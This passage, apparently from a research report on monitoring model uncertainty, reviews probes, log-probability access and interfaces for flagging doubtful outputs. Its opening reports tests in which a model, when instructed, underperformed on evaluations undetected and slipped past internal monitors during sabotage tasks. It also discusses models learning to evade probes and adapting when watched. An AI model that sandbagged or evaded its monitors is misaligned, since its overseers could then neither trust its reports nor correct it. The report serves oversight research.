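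Most evidence that a model can evade its monitors comes from tests in which researchers told it to. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model underperformed on evaluations without being detected, and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In longer tasks, the model presumably has to write down some of the steps that would give it away.

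These results show that Astra can do this, but not that it does so unprompted. OpenAI also reports that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. That comparison is less convincing because monitorability also changed. If the system that raises the flags reads the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour it no longer detects.

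Reading hidden states instead of text doesn't fully solve the problem, because researchers have shown in lab experiments that training can enable a model to evade probes it never encountered.

The natural test for deliberate concealment is to vary whether the model has reason to think it is being monitored. Side effects of training should distort the signal equally in both conditions. If stated confidence or the chain of thought is less informative only when the model believes it is being monitored, the model is adapting its output to the monitor. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, because the model might assume it is always being watched.

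### Refitting and retesting the probes

No single measurement covers all these problems, so a developer needs several checks after each training run. The first is to run the old probe unchanged on the new model, train a new probe, and test both on answers that neither was trained on. The answers also need to be graded again, because the new model won't give the same answers as the old one.

If the old probe fails and the new one works, training has probably moved the information elsewhere in the hidden states, and replacing the probe is enough. If both fail, the information has become weaker or taken a form that this kind of probe can't read. If AUROC is unchanged and only ECE has risen, the developer can keep the probe and rescale its output.

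A small test can easily miss a real decline. By the usual approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.07 with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and about 0.02 with 1,000 of each. A fall from 0.75 to 0.70 would therefore be hard to detect with 200 marked answers but clear with 2,000.

The base model is a useful reference for token probabilities. He et al. used a base model's calibrated probabilities to correct those of its chat version with only a few examples per task. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also uses the base model to correct confidence, without changing the chat model's weights. Developers always have the base model, but outside supervisors have it only if the developer has released it.

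### Keeping some signals out of training

A developer who trains on one signal should reserve others for testing. For example, if the reward depends on stated confidence, the developer can use a probe and the agreement between repeated answers only for testing. Training can still make the reserved signals worse by accident, because it changes the model they depend on, but the reward doesn't favor defeating them.

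Choosing between training runs can undermine this separation. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms from a reserved probe. That version may make the fewest errors, or its errors may be the hardest for the probe to detect. The developer has put selection pressure on the probe even though it was never part of the reward. It's safer to use one set of signals to choose a version and another to test it.

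The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that the developer also has to confirm that no grader received the reserved signals. Before release, it has to search every grader's inputs for the chain of thought, probe scores and any other signal that should be absent.

### Comparing the channels

Testing several signals on the same marked answers helps identify what went wrong. The interpretations below are the most likely, but each would need a follow-up test.

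| Change after training | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities have a higher ECE but the same AUROC | Preference training sharpened them evenly | Rescale on new marked answers |
| Token probabilities have a lower AUROC, repeated answers still disagree on the errors | Preference training sharpened them unevenly | Use repeated answers to find errors |
| Stated confidence has a lower AUROC, the probe does not | The reward favoured confident wording | Use the probe and correct the reward |
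| The chain of thought contains fewer doubts, accuracy is unchanged | Graders saw the chain, or the model writes less of its reasoning down | Check the graders' inputs and compare chain lengths |
| Signals are worse only when the model has been told of a monitor | The model adapts to monitoring | Stop relying on those signals |

Comparing signals is a useful check only if they can fail separately. Repeated answers are sampled from the model's token probabilities, so preference training can make both signals look more certain at once. Agreement between these two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either one and a probe trained on answers marked right or wrong.

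eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that in August 2026 OpenAI was supplementing its chain-of-thought monitoring with classifiers that read the model's internal activations. After the Astra results, OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought. It has also released data and code from its monitorability tests and added results to the published system cards of earlier models, going back to o3. Other developers can now run some of the same tests on each new version of a model, although part of the suite relies on private data.

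### Testing whether confidence predicts choices

In the experiments by Google DeepMind and Princeton, a model's internal confidence influenced when it declined to answer. After training, a developer can therefore also check whether the model's reported confidence still predicts when it declines.

The scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues is a convenient way to check whether a model's stated confidence matches its decisions to answer. The developer tells the model the penalty for a wrong answer, lets it answer or decline, and asks for its confidence in a separate conversation. A correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0. A model with a confidence of 0.7 should answer when the threshold is 0.5, where the penalty is 1 point, because its expected score is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 1 = 0.4$. It should decline when the threshold is 0.9, where the penalty is 9 points, because the expected score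 for answering is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 9 = -2$.

Suppose that after training the model states 95% confidence on almost every question but still declines to answer a third of them at the 0.9 threshold. In another run, the developer has it answer those questions and finds that most of the answers are wrong. The model's choices about when to answer still contain information about its errors that its stated confidence no longer does, which suggests that training damaged the stated confidence more than the model's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. If the model instead answers every question at every threshold, either it has lost that ability or training has changed its choices too, and the probe results can help to tell which.

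An outside supervisor can run this test with only text access and some marked questions. The test loses its value if a developer trains the model on the same scoring instructions, because the model may then learn when to decline on this test without behaving the same way elsewhere. Choices in ordinary work are harder to train for. A supervisor can record how often the model looks up a source, runs its code before handing it over, or asks the user a question, and check whether it does these things more often when its stated confidence is low.

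## Who decides which signals a supervisor may see

A supervisor can rescale token probabilities or refit a probe only if someone supplies the necessary data, and the largest providers have been supplying less of it. Customers use commercial models through an API, an interface that takes requests from their software and returns the fields the provider chooses to include. Other supervisors depend on a contract, the law, or running the model themselves for access.

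| Supervisor | Text | Reasoning | Log-probabilities | Hidden states | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API customer | Yes | Usually a summary | From some models | No | Ending at OpenAI |
| Operator of an open-weight model | Yes | In full | In full | Yes | Yes, within the licence |
| Contracted evaluator | Yes | By contract | By contract | By contract | By contract |
| Regulator (European Commission) | Yes | On request | On request | Possibly, on request | No express right |
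| Developer's own staff | Yes | In full | In full | Yes | Yes |

The staff row shows the access that is technically possible, which a company may restrict. The operator of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) has every kind of access, but may have to give up a model that suits the task better. A customer who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company has the access shown in the first row.

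Retraining belongs in the table because training with a calibration reward improved stated confidence far more than changing how the prompt asked for it. Self-serve fine-tuning lets customers train a model further on their own examples. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed it to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. After that, a customer who wants better stated confidence from an OpenAI model can change only the prompt.

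### Which models return log-probabilities

According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra doesn't support log-probabilities, or custom values for temperature and top_p, the settings that control how randomly it picks tokens. For the rest of the GPT-6 family, access to log-probabilities depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove any request for log-probabilities unless the effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't offer "none", but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so these three should return log-probabilities when they answer without reasoning, though the guide only implies this. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, doesn't mention log-probabilities, so customers have to test whether the model returns them.

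Sources conflict on whether OpenAI provides log-probabilities for the earlier GPT-5 series. An article that O'Reilly republished from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum states that it provides none for GPT-5 models. But users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested the API and got them from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, with server errors on some models when they requested several alternatives per token. One user quoted a refusal for the original GPT-5 models, on the grounds that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. Both accounts can be right if the article describes only the original models.

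Anthropic's guide to using OpenAI's software library with Claude lists the log-probability field as always empty (*OpenAI SDK 相容性* in the Chinese edition). According to the O'Reilly article, Anthropic has never provided these values.

Google used to provide log-probabilities for its Gemini models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them but the two newer models didn't. The reply was that this was intended and that no 3.X model returns them any more. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but this one agrees with what J_Kvt had found on both of Google's APIs.

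The best evidence on xAI and on hosted open-weight models comes from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent a request to every endpoint (one model as served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, including every available xAI model.

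| Models | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently, with reasoning switched off |
| Claude | No |
| Gemini 3.X | No |
| Grok | Yes in 2025, for the 8 likeliest tokens; later models need a test |
| Open-weight models from a hosting company | From some hosts, for 5 to 20 tokens |
| Open-weight models run in-house | Yes, for the whole vocabulary |

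Except in the last row, a supervisor gets at most a short list for each token, which is enough to compute surprisal but often not enough to compute entropy.

The log-probabilities of a final answer carry little information after a chain of thought, so supervisors lose little by not having them when a model reasons. Those of the reasoning tokens would be more useful, and the O'Reilly article calls for providers to return these too. The fixed temperature affects semantic entropy, the other main method. Farquhar and colleagues chose their own settings when they sampled repeated answers, but a supervisor of Astra has to use OpenAI's. If OpenAI made its sampling less random, the answers would agree more often and semantic entropy would fall, even if the model made just as many mistakes.

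### Summaries in place of reasoning

According to the O'Reilly article, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI return only a summary of their models' reasoning, and OpenAI gives even that only to customers who have supplied a valid government ID. Grok's reasoning models return less when used through Google Cloud, whose *Reasoning for Grok Models* describes a response with a count of the reasoning tokens but no separate field for the reasoning.

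If a summary of a model's reasoning shows no doubt, a supervisor can't tell whether the model expressed none or the summary left it out. Reasoning models' wording is already a loose guide to their internal confidence, and a summary rephrases it. OpenAI describes Astra's chain of thought as less monitorable than its predecessor's, so the summary condenses a text that was already less useful for monitoring.

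Hidden reasoning also rules out the resampling test that Gani and colleagues used to estimate confidence. The test restarts a model partway through its reasoning, which requires writing the first part of that reasoning into the model's turn. No major provider allows this. Anthropic used to let customers write the opening of Claude's answer, but stopped with the Claude 4.6 models.

### Copying, cost and safety

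Neither the changelog entry on Astra nor the reply about Gemini gives a reason for withholding log-probabilities. OpenAI did explain why it hides its models' reasoning. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, its 2024 announcement of its first reasoning model, cited user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to keep the chain of thought useful for monitoring. OpenAI didn't want to train the chain to be presentable or to show users an unfiltered one.

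That is a good reason not to publish raw reasoning, but it doesn't apply to the log-probabilities of the answer, which reveal nothing offensive and which developers don't have to train to make fit to publish.

The usual explanation for withholding log-probabilities is distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Log-probabilities make this more efficient. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.705, Sydney 0.259 and Melbourne 0.035, one response with log-probabilities contains all three numbers. From text alone, a competitor would need about 320 sampled answers to estimate the 0.705 to within 0.05. The concern is sound, though a competitor can still distil from text, only more slowly.

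Log-probabilities can also leak parts of the model itself. The logits are $z = W h$, where $W$ is the model's last matrix and $h$ is the last hidden state, a list of $d$ numbers. Suppose $d$ is 2 and three prompts lead to the hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third set of logits is the sum of the first two, whatever $W$ contains. In general, at most $d$ sets of logits can be linearly independent, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. An attacker who collects enough sets can count the independent ones to find $d$. (Log-probabilities differ from logits by a constant in each set, which adds at most one to the count.) Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this structure in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to recover the last matrix of commercial models, up to a change of coordinates. Chauvin and colleagues also cite work that reconstructs a hidden prompt from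 log-probabilities.

However, an attacker with one matrix is still far from having a copy of the model. An attacker who receives only the top 20 tokens also needs a way to push other tokens onto the list, such as a setting that raises a chosen token's logit. A provider can remove that setting and still return the list.

Cost is the weakest of the three reasons. The model computes a probability for every token anyway, and the O'Reilly article argues that returning some of them would cost almost nothing.

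One customer wrote in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* that their company had used log-probabilities to judge how much to trust answers drawn from documents, and had to drop the check when it moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. Microsoft's API reference recommends log-probabilities for the same purpose in speech transcription, "to understand the model's confidence".

The main replacement for token log-probabilities is repeated sampling. In tests by Liang and colleagues, it ranked short factual answers nearly as well as token probabilities did, so the customer mostly loses money and time. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $10 per million output tokens. If an answer takes 500 tokens, including reasoning, ten extra answers cost 5 cents, and checking 100,000 questions this way costs $5,000 before any charge for input. Log-probabilities for the original answers would need no extra generation.

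A cheaper option is to have GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning off, read each question and answer and judge whether the answer is right. The supervisor would use the probability of "true" as the score. At $0.10 per million input tokens, 100,000 checks of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $20. But the score measures a smaller model's confidence in a larger model's answer. It may be lowest on questions that are merely too hard for Luna, so the supervisor would first have to test it on answers already marked right or wrong.

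The risk of copying justifies withholding full reasoning and long lists of probabilities for every token, but it does little to justify withholding a single confidence score per answer, which would meet most of a supervisor's needs.

### Detecting a model that has changed without notice

A supervisor who has to refit thresholds for each new version of a model can also use log-probabilities to detect when the model changes. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and as little as two weeks for a preview, so there is at least some time to mark new answers and refit. Retirement notices don't help if a provider changes a model but keeps its name.

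Chauvin and colleagues devised a very cheap way to detect this. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. The values fluctuate between identical requests, partly because a server processes each request in a batch with other people's. So they repeat the request, average each token's log-probability over the earlier and the later responses, and take the mean absolute difference over $n$ tokens:

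$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$

If one token averages -0.35 before and -0.60 after, and another averages -1.35 before and -1.05 after, the absolute differences are 0.25 and 0.30, and their mean, $S$, is 0.275. To test whether that is more than noise, a program shuffles all the responses into two random groups many times and counts how often they differ by at least as much. If that happens in 3 of 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is 0.003.

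They tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters, using ten responses from each side. Some alterations were as small as one further training step on a single example. The alternatives were a short algebra exam and a statistical comparison of longer responses.

| Method | AUROC | Cost per year of hourly requests |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
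| Algebra exam | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of response texts | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two overlap, so the overall AUROC doesn't settle which is better, though the difference in cost is clear. The log-probabilities did reveal much smaller changes, except after LoRA, a kind of training that alters the weights very little and that every method had trouble detecting.

Chauvin and colleagues then sent hourly requests to 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They counted a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities had typically moved by a factor of about 2.7, so the researchers would have missed smaller changes. The causes are unknown. They could include new weights, compression to save memory or different hardware. In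 one case, at a host named Chutes, the cause was probably a superficial change in how the tokens were decoded. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a host will serve them the same way from month to month. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes.

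A provider can make log-probability monitoring harder or end it altogether. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, that raises the cost of monitoring from $0.14 a year to about $1.70, which is still very little. Withdrawing log-probabilities makes this monitoring impossible. A customer of Astra who wants to check whether the model has changed must compare texts or repeat an exam instead, which costs roughly a thousand times as much and is less sensitive to small changes.

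### Evaluators and the state

Some outsiders may get more access than customers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a developer, and committed Anthropic to them. The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. But working inside a company doesn't by itself determine what an evaluator can read. To judge a model's uncertainty independently, evaluators would need permission to run the model on their own questions and record its hidden states, and the freedom to report unwelcome results. Without those terms, they could be limited to transcripts and summaries that the developer had selected.

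The European Commission has the clearest legal route to internal signals. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". "Further appropriate technical means" looks broad enough to cover hidden states and weights, though the wording doesn't mention either. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been able to enforce these powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little record of their use. The powers also don't directly help a hospital or a bank that wants a confidence score with each answer.

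The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 appears to give outsiders less access. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls by reading documents and interviewing staff. The accord as described does not require companies to show token probabilities to anyone outside, and no court could enforce it.

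### Partial access

A provider could offer supervisors several levels of access between text alone and full access without revealing much that a competitor could copy. At each level, someone could alter the signal, and the supervisor needs a way to detect changes.

| Arrangement | Who could alter the signal unnoticed | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score computed by the provider | The provider, by changing the formula or the scale | Marked answers from ordinary work |
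| Rounded log-probabilities | The provider, by adjusting values before rounding | A fixed request, repeated over time |
| Log-probabilities released later | The provider, during the delay | A fingerprint of the values, published with the answer |
| On-site access | The developer, by supplying a different version | Comparison with the public model |
| Independently run probe | The developer, by training against the probe or changing its inputs | A second probe that the developer hasn't seen |

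The technical obstacles to a confidence score look small. A provider could compute the score with RAUQ, a probe, or semantic entropy on extra samples that it never shows. OpenAI already runs comparable systems for a different purpose. They check Astra's agent work for signs of misalignment after the fact, and can raise an alert or stop a conversation for review.

The customer would have to trust the number, but could test it. Suppose the provider inflates its scores so that answers with an 80% chance of being right are scored 0.9. Among 200 such answers, the supervisor would expect about 180 to be right, give or take 8, but would find about 160. The answers used for this check should come from ordinary work, because a provider could recognise a public test and take more care with it. Chauvin and colleagues make the same point about providers that might recognise monitoring requests. Rescaling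 the scores would correct this kind of inflation, but it would not fix a formula that ranks answers badly.

Rounding removes precision that a supervisor rarely needs. If a provider rounds each log-probability to the nearest 0.1, no value changes by more than 0.05, and a surprisal of 0.35 stays clearly below one of 1.35. The change statistic $S$ changes by at most 0.1, so shifts as large as those Chauvin and colleagues counted in commercial endpoints would still be visible, but the effect of a single training step might not be. Rounding also distorts the exact relation between logits that attackers use to recover the last matrix. It protects less against distillation, because a student model can learn from 0.7 almost as well as from 0.705.

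Delaying the release of the uncertainty values does little to prevent copying, because a competitor can wait. Supervisors also couldn't use delayed values to decide whether to rely on an answer today, though they could still use them to investigate an accident or refit a threshold. To make later edits detectable, the provider could publish a cryptographic hash of the recorded values with each answer. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. When the provider releases the values, the supervisor recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. A match shows that nobody changed the record after the hash was published, but not that the record was accurate to begin with.

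On-site evaluators can train their own probes on the developer's machines, so they depend least on what the developer chooses to compute. But they can't easily tell whether the model they are given is the one customers use. If the public API returned log-probabilities, they could compare the two using the test by Chauvin and colleagues. Otherwise they have to compare texts, which distinguished altered models much less well (0.670, against 0.915 with log-probabilities). Withdrawing log-probabilities from customers therefore also makes it harder for evaluators to check that they have been given the right model.

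Cryptography may eventually close this gap. Chauvin and colleagues cite zkLLM, a method that lets a provider prove that an output came from a particular model without revealing the weights. Each proof takes several minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model, which is far too long for everyday use. TOPLOC is faster and requires much less computation, but the provider still has to take part.

An evaluator with its own probe can either run it on hidden states sent by the developer or give the probe to the developer. Sending hidden states exposes far more than sending log-probabilities would. For the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, one layer produces 4,096 numbers per token, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each, and these may reveal the user's text as well as the model's workings. If the developer receives the probe instead, only a score needs to leave its systems, but it can then see exactly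 what the probe reads and could train a model to score well on it.

As a reasonable compromise, the evaluator can run the probe inside the developer's systems, on machines the evaluator controls, and keep a second probe in reserve, trained on different questions and a different layer. If the first probe still shows low uncertainty after an update but the second starts flagging more answers, the evaluator can have people check a sample of the answers on which the probes disagree. If most of those answers are wrong, the update has made the first probe less reliable, whether or not anyone intended it to.

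## Showing uncertainty so that people check the right outputs

A good uncertainty signal is useful only if the person who sees it acts on it. The interface designer chooses what to mark (a word, a claim or a whole answer) and how to mark it, for example with a number, a hedging phrase, a colour or a place in a review queue. Someone also has to set the uncertainty threshold for marking an output.

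The best way to judge these choices is to measure how many errors people catch and how much time they spend, because ratings can mislead. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people rated a search tool 4.2 on average without confidence highlights, 3.9 with low-confidence values highlighted, and 3.7 with both low- and high-confidence values highlighted. On routine tasks, they were about equally accurate with all three versions. A designer who relied on the ratings would drop the highlights without checking whether they help when the tool is wrong.

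### A reviewer with time for 200 checks

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer has time to check 200 closely and catches 80% of the errors there. The reviewer skims the other 800 and catches 20% of the errors in passing. If $k$ of the errors are among the 200, the expected number caught is

$E = 0.8k + 0.2(100 - k)$

| How the reviewer works | Caught by close checks | Caught in passing | Total |
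|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the 200 at random ($k = 20$) | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Uses a signal that puts 60 errors in the 200 | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| Uses the signal and ignores unmarked outputs | 48 | 0 | 48 |
| Uses the signal but checks marked outputs carelessly, catching 40% | 24 | 8 | 32 |

If the scores of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width, a signal needs an AUROC of about 0.81 to put 60 errors in the 200. Some probes and token-based scores in earlier sections reach that on short factual questions.

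The third row shows over-reliance, which means trusting an output more than the evidence warrants. The reviewer takes the absence of a mark as a sign that the output is right. The signal is still worth using, but a weaker one might not be. A reviewer who ignores unmarked outputs catches $0.8k$ errors, so at least 40 of the 200 marked outputs must be wrong for this to match random checking with skimming. That requires an AUROC of about 0.68, and many signals score lower on unfamiliar tasks.

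Skimming the unmarked outputs takes longer than ignoring them, but it can find errors almost as quickly as closely checking the marked ones. If skimming takes 15 seconds per output, a supervisor can skim all 800 unmarked outputs in 200 minutes and catch eight errors, or one every 25 minutes. Close checks of marked outputs, at five minutes each, catch one every 21 minutes. Spending the 200 minutes on close checks of 40 random unmarked outputs would catch fewer than two errors.

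The fourth row illustrates alarm fatigue. Of the 200 marked outputs, 140 are right, so the reviewer usually finds no error and may start to check less carefully. Once close checks catch only 40% of errors, the signal has no advantage over random checking.

The 20% figure for errors caught in passing may also be too optimistic. The signal misses the 40 errors that the model made confidently, including popular misconceptions that the reviewer may share.

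### What readers infer from the wording

Many products don't mark uncertainty at all, so people have to judge a model's confidence from its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 301 people and three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini). Participants read each answer with an explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models' internal confidence, taken from token probabilities, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance (0.5).

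Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because the formula that Steyvers and colleagues print counts a tie as a loss, which penalises people who reuse round numbers. But the readers were clearly too trusting on multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The extra text didn't help them spot errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. So a product that explains every answer at length can make people more confident without making them better at spotting errors.

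Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In that subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and ranked answers better. This was a simulation, since no participant saw a full set of matched answers. The improvement also depends on models stating their confidence faithfully, which few do without special training.

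Small changes in wording can have large effects on how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The percentages the paper lists are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the order of similar phrases could easily change in a larger test. The difference between doubt and certainty is far too large to be chance.

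Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether it matters who seems to be in doubt. They gave 404 people eight hard medical questions, and most of the people could see answers from a fictional AI search engine. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", on half of the answers, and another saw impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence that first-person wording matters than a direct difference between the two kinds of hedge would be.

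The hedges in this trial appeared on right and wrong answers alike, so they carried little or no information about which answers to doubt. They probably helped because the AI was wrong half the time and any reason to look elsewhere was useful. With a model that is right 95% of the time, hedges placed like this would mostly lead people to check correct answers.

### Marking words, steps and whole answers

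Highlighting lets a reader see which parts of an output are uncertain. In an early test, reported in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers three short tasks with flawed code from Codex, an OpenAI model, and a limit of ten minutes per task. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens that the model had given a probability below 0.694, and one with highlights on tokens that a programmer would probably need to edit.

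| Highlights | Average time | Unit tests passed | Highlighted tokens that programmers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 min | 38.3% | – |
| Improbable tokens | 9.58 min | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| Likely edits | 8.61 min | 50.0% | 64.7% |

Programmers were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted. The differences in tests passed look large but were not significant with 30 people. Highlighting improbable tokens had no measurable benefit over showing the code alone.

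Token probabilities did badly here because code, like prose, can be worded in many ways. The highlights marked new variable names and correct keywords such as "class" and "return", but missed some obvious mistakes. The predicted edits came close to an answer key because nine other programmers had already corrected the same code. Six worked on each task, and the researchers highlighted whatever at least four of the six had changed. Their result is best read as an estimate of what a very good signal could do, since a commercial tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet.

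In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three levels of detail for showing uncertainty in a trial with 192 people. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other three saw either a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on doubtful words.

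| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

No display significantly improved accuracy or saved time. Word shading made people agree with the AI more often, and the increase was about the same for wrong answers (from 51.7% to 57.3%) as for right ones. Readers may have taken the unshaded words as confirmed, a mistake that attention heat maps can also cause.

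The diagram of reasoning steps reduced outside checking, but it didn't save time or improve accuracy. People clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without any display, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability without other sources, though one would expect a good substitute for checking to make people faster or more accurate.

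This trial can't separate the effect of the level of detail from that of the signal's quality, because the word shading used token probabilities while the other two displays used the model's stated confidence. The researchers also deliberately left the signals unchanged, including cases where the model was confident and wrong.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns a long answer into a ranked list of specific points to check, and explains how each one might be wrong and how to verify it. Eighteen people each reviewed one answer with U-Lens and another whose sentences were labelled low, medium or high confidence. They had to choose five points to check in each answer.

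With U-Lens, people spent an average of 4.87 of their five checks on real errors, compared with 3.25 with the labels. The whole task took 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8, so they examined about twice as many real errors per minute. They also judged more of the checked points correctly (72.5% against 62.5%), but this difference was not significant. They chose the tool's main recommended action in only 43 of 90 checks, so they weren't simply following it.

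These results depend on a list that was nearly always right about where the errors were. They also don't show how many errors people missed elsewhere in the text. Several participants worried about missing such errors, and one said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". The third row of the review example shows the same behaviour.

Marking claims precisely is difficult. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a prompted language model used as a detector marked text overlapping with 74.9% of 10,066 labelled hallucinations. Marks that were too long exceeded the labelled passage by 23 words on average, and those that were too short fell short by 31. Human labellers had mislabelled 64% of the passages that the detector missed entirely. A designer can allow for this imprecision by marking the whole sentence and saying which part is in doubt.

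### Thresholds and false alarms

Speech recognition is well suited to testing thresholds because a transcript has a known correct version. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025), 36 people corrected German transcripts in a single pass while listening to the recording. One interface underlined about 4% of the words, another 13% to 21%, and a third none.

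People removed 47% of the errors when the interface underlined nothing, 48% when it made a few marks and 45% when it made many. These differences are no larger than one would expect by chance. But a few marks changed which errors people fixed. The odds of correcting an error were 2.6 times as high if it was underlined. Since the total stayed the same, people must have fixed fewer of the unmarked errors. Many marks had no clear effect, even on the marked errors.

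False alarms help to explain this. Only about 6% of the words were wrong, so when the interface underlined at least 13%, more than half of the underlined words had to be correct. The confidence scores of Whisper, the system that made the transcripts, had a respectable AUROC of 0.83 across recordings, but a high AUROC can still come with many false alarms when errors are rare. Even with a threshold chosen for each recording, only 48% of the marked words were wrong, and the marks missed 46% of the errors.

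The best threshold depends on what errors cost. In the review example, a close check catches 60 percentage points more of the errors than skimming does. If an output has a probability $p$ of being wrong, a missed error costs $L$ minutes of later work, and a close check takes $c$ extra minutes, the check is worthwhile when

$0.6\,p\,L > c$

With $c = 5$ and $L = 50$, that means checking every output with more than a 17% chance of being wrong, or a confidence below about 0.83. If a missed error wastes 500 minutes instead of 50, the confidence threshold rises to about 0.98.

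This calculation works only if the confidence scores are calibrated. A threshold of 0.83 would let through the answers that Eternis-Forecaster 8B gave with a confidence of 0.93, although 30% of them were wrong. A reviewer with a fixed number of checks can avoid this problem by checking the least certain outputs first, which requires only that the scores rank the outputs well.

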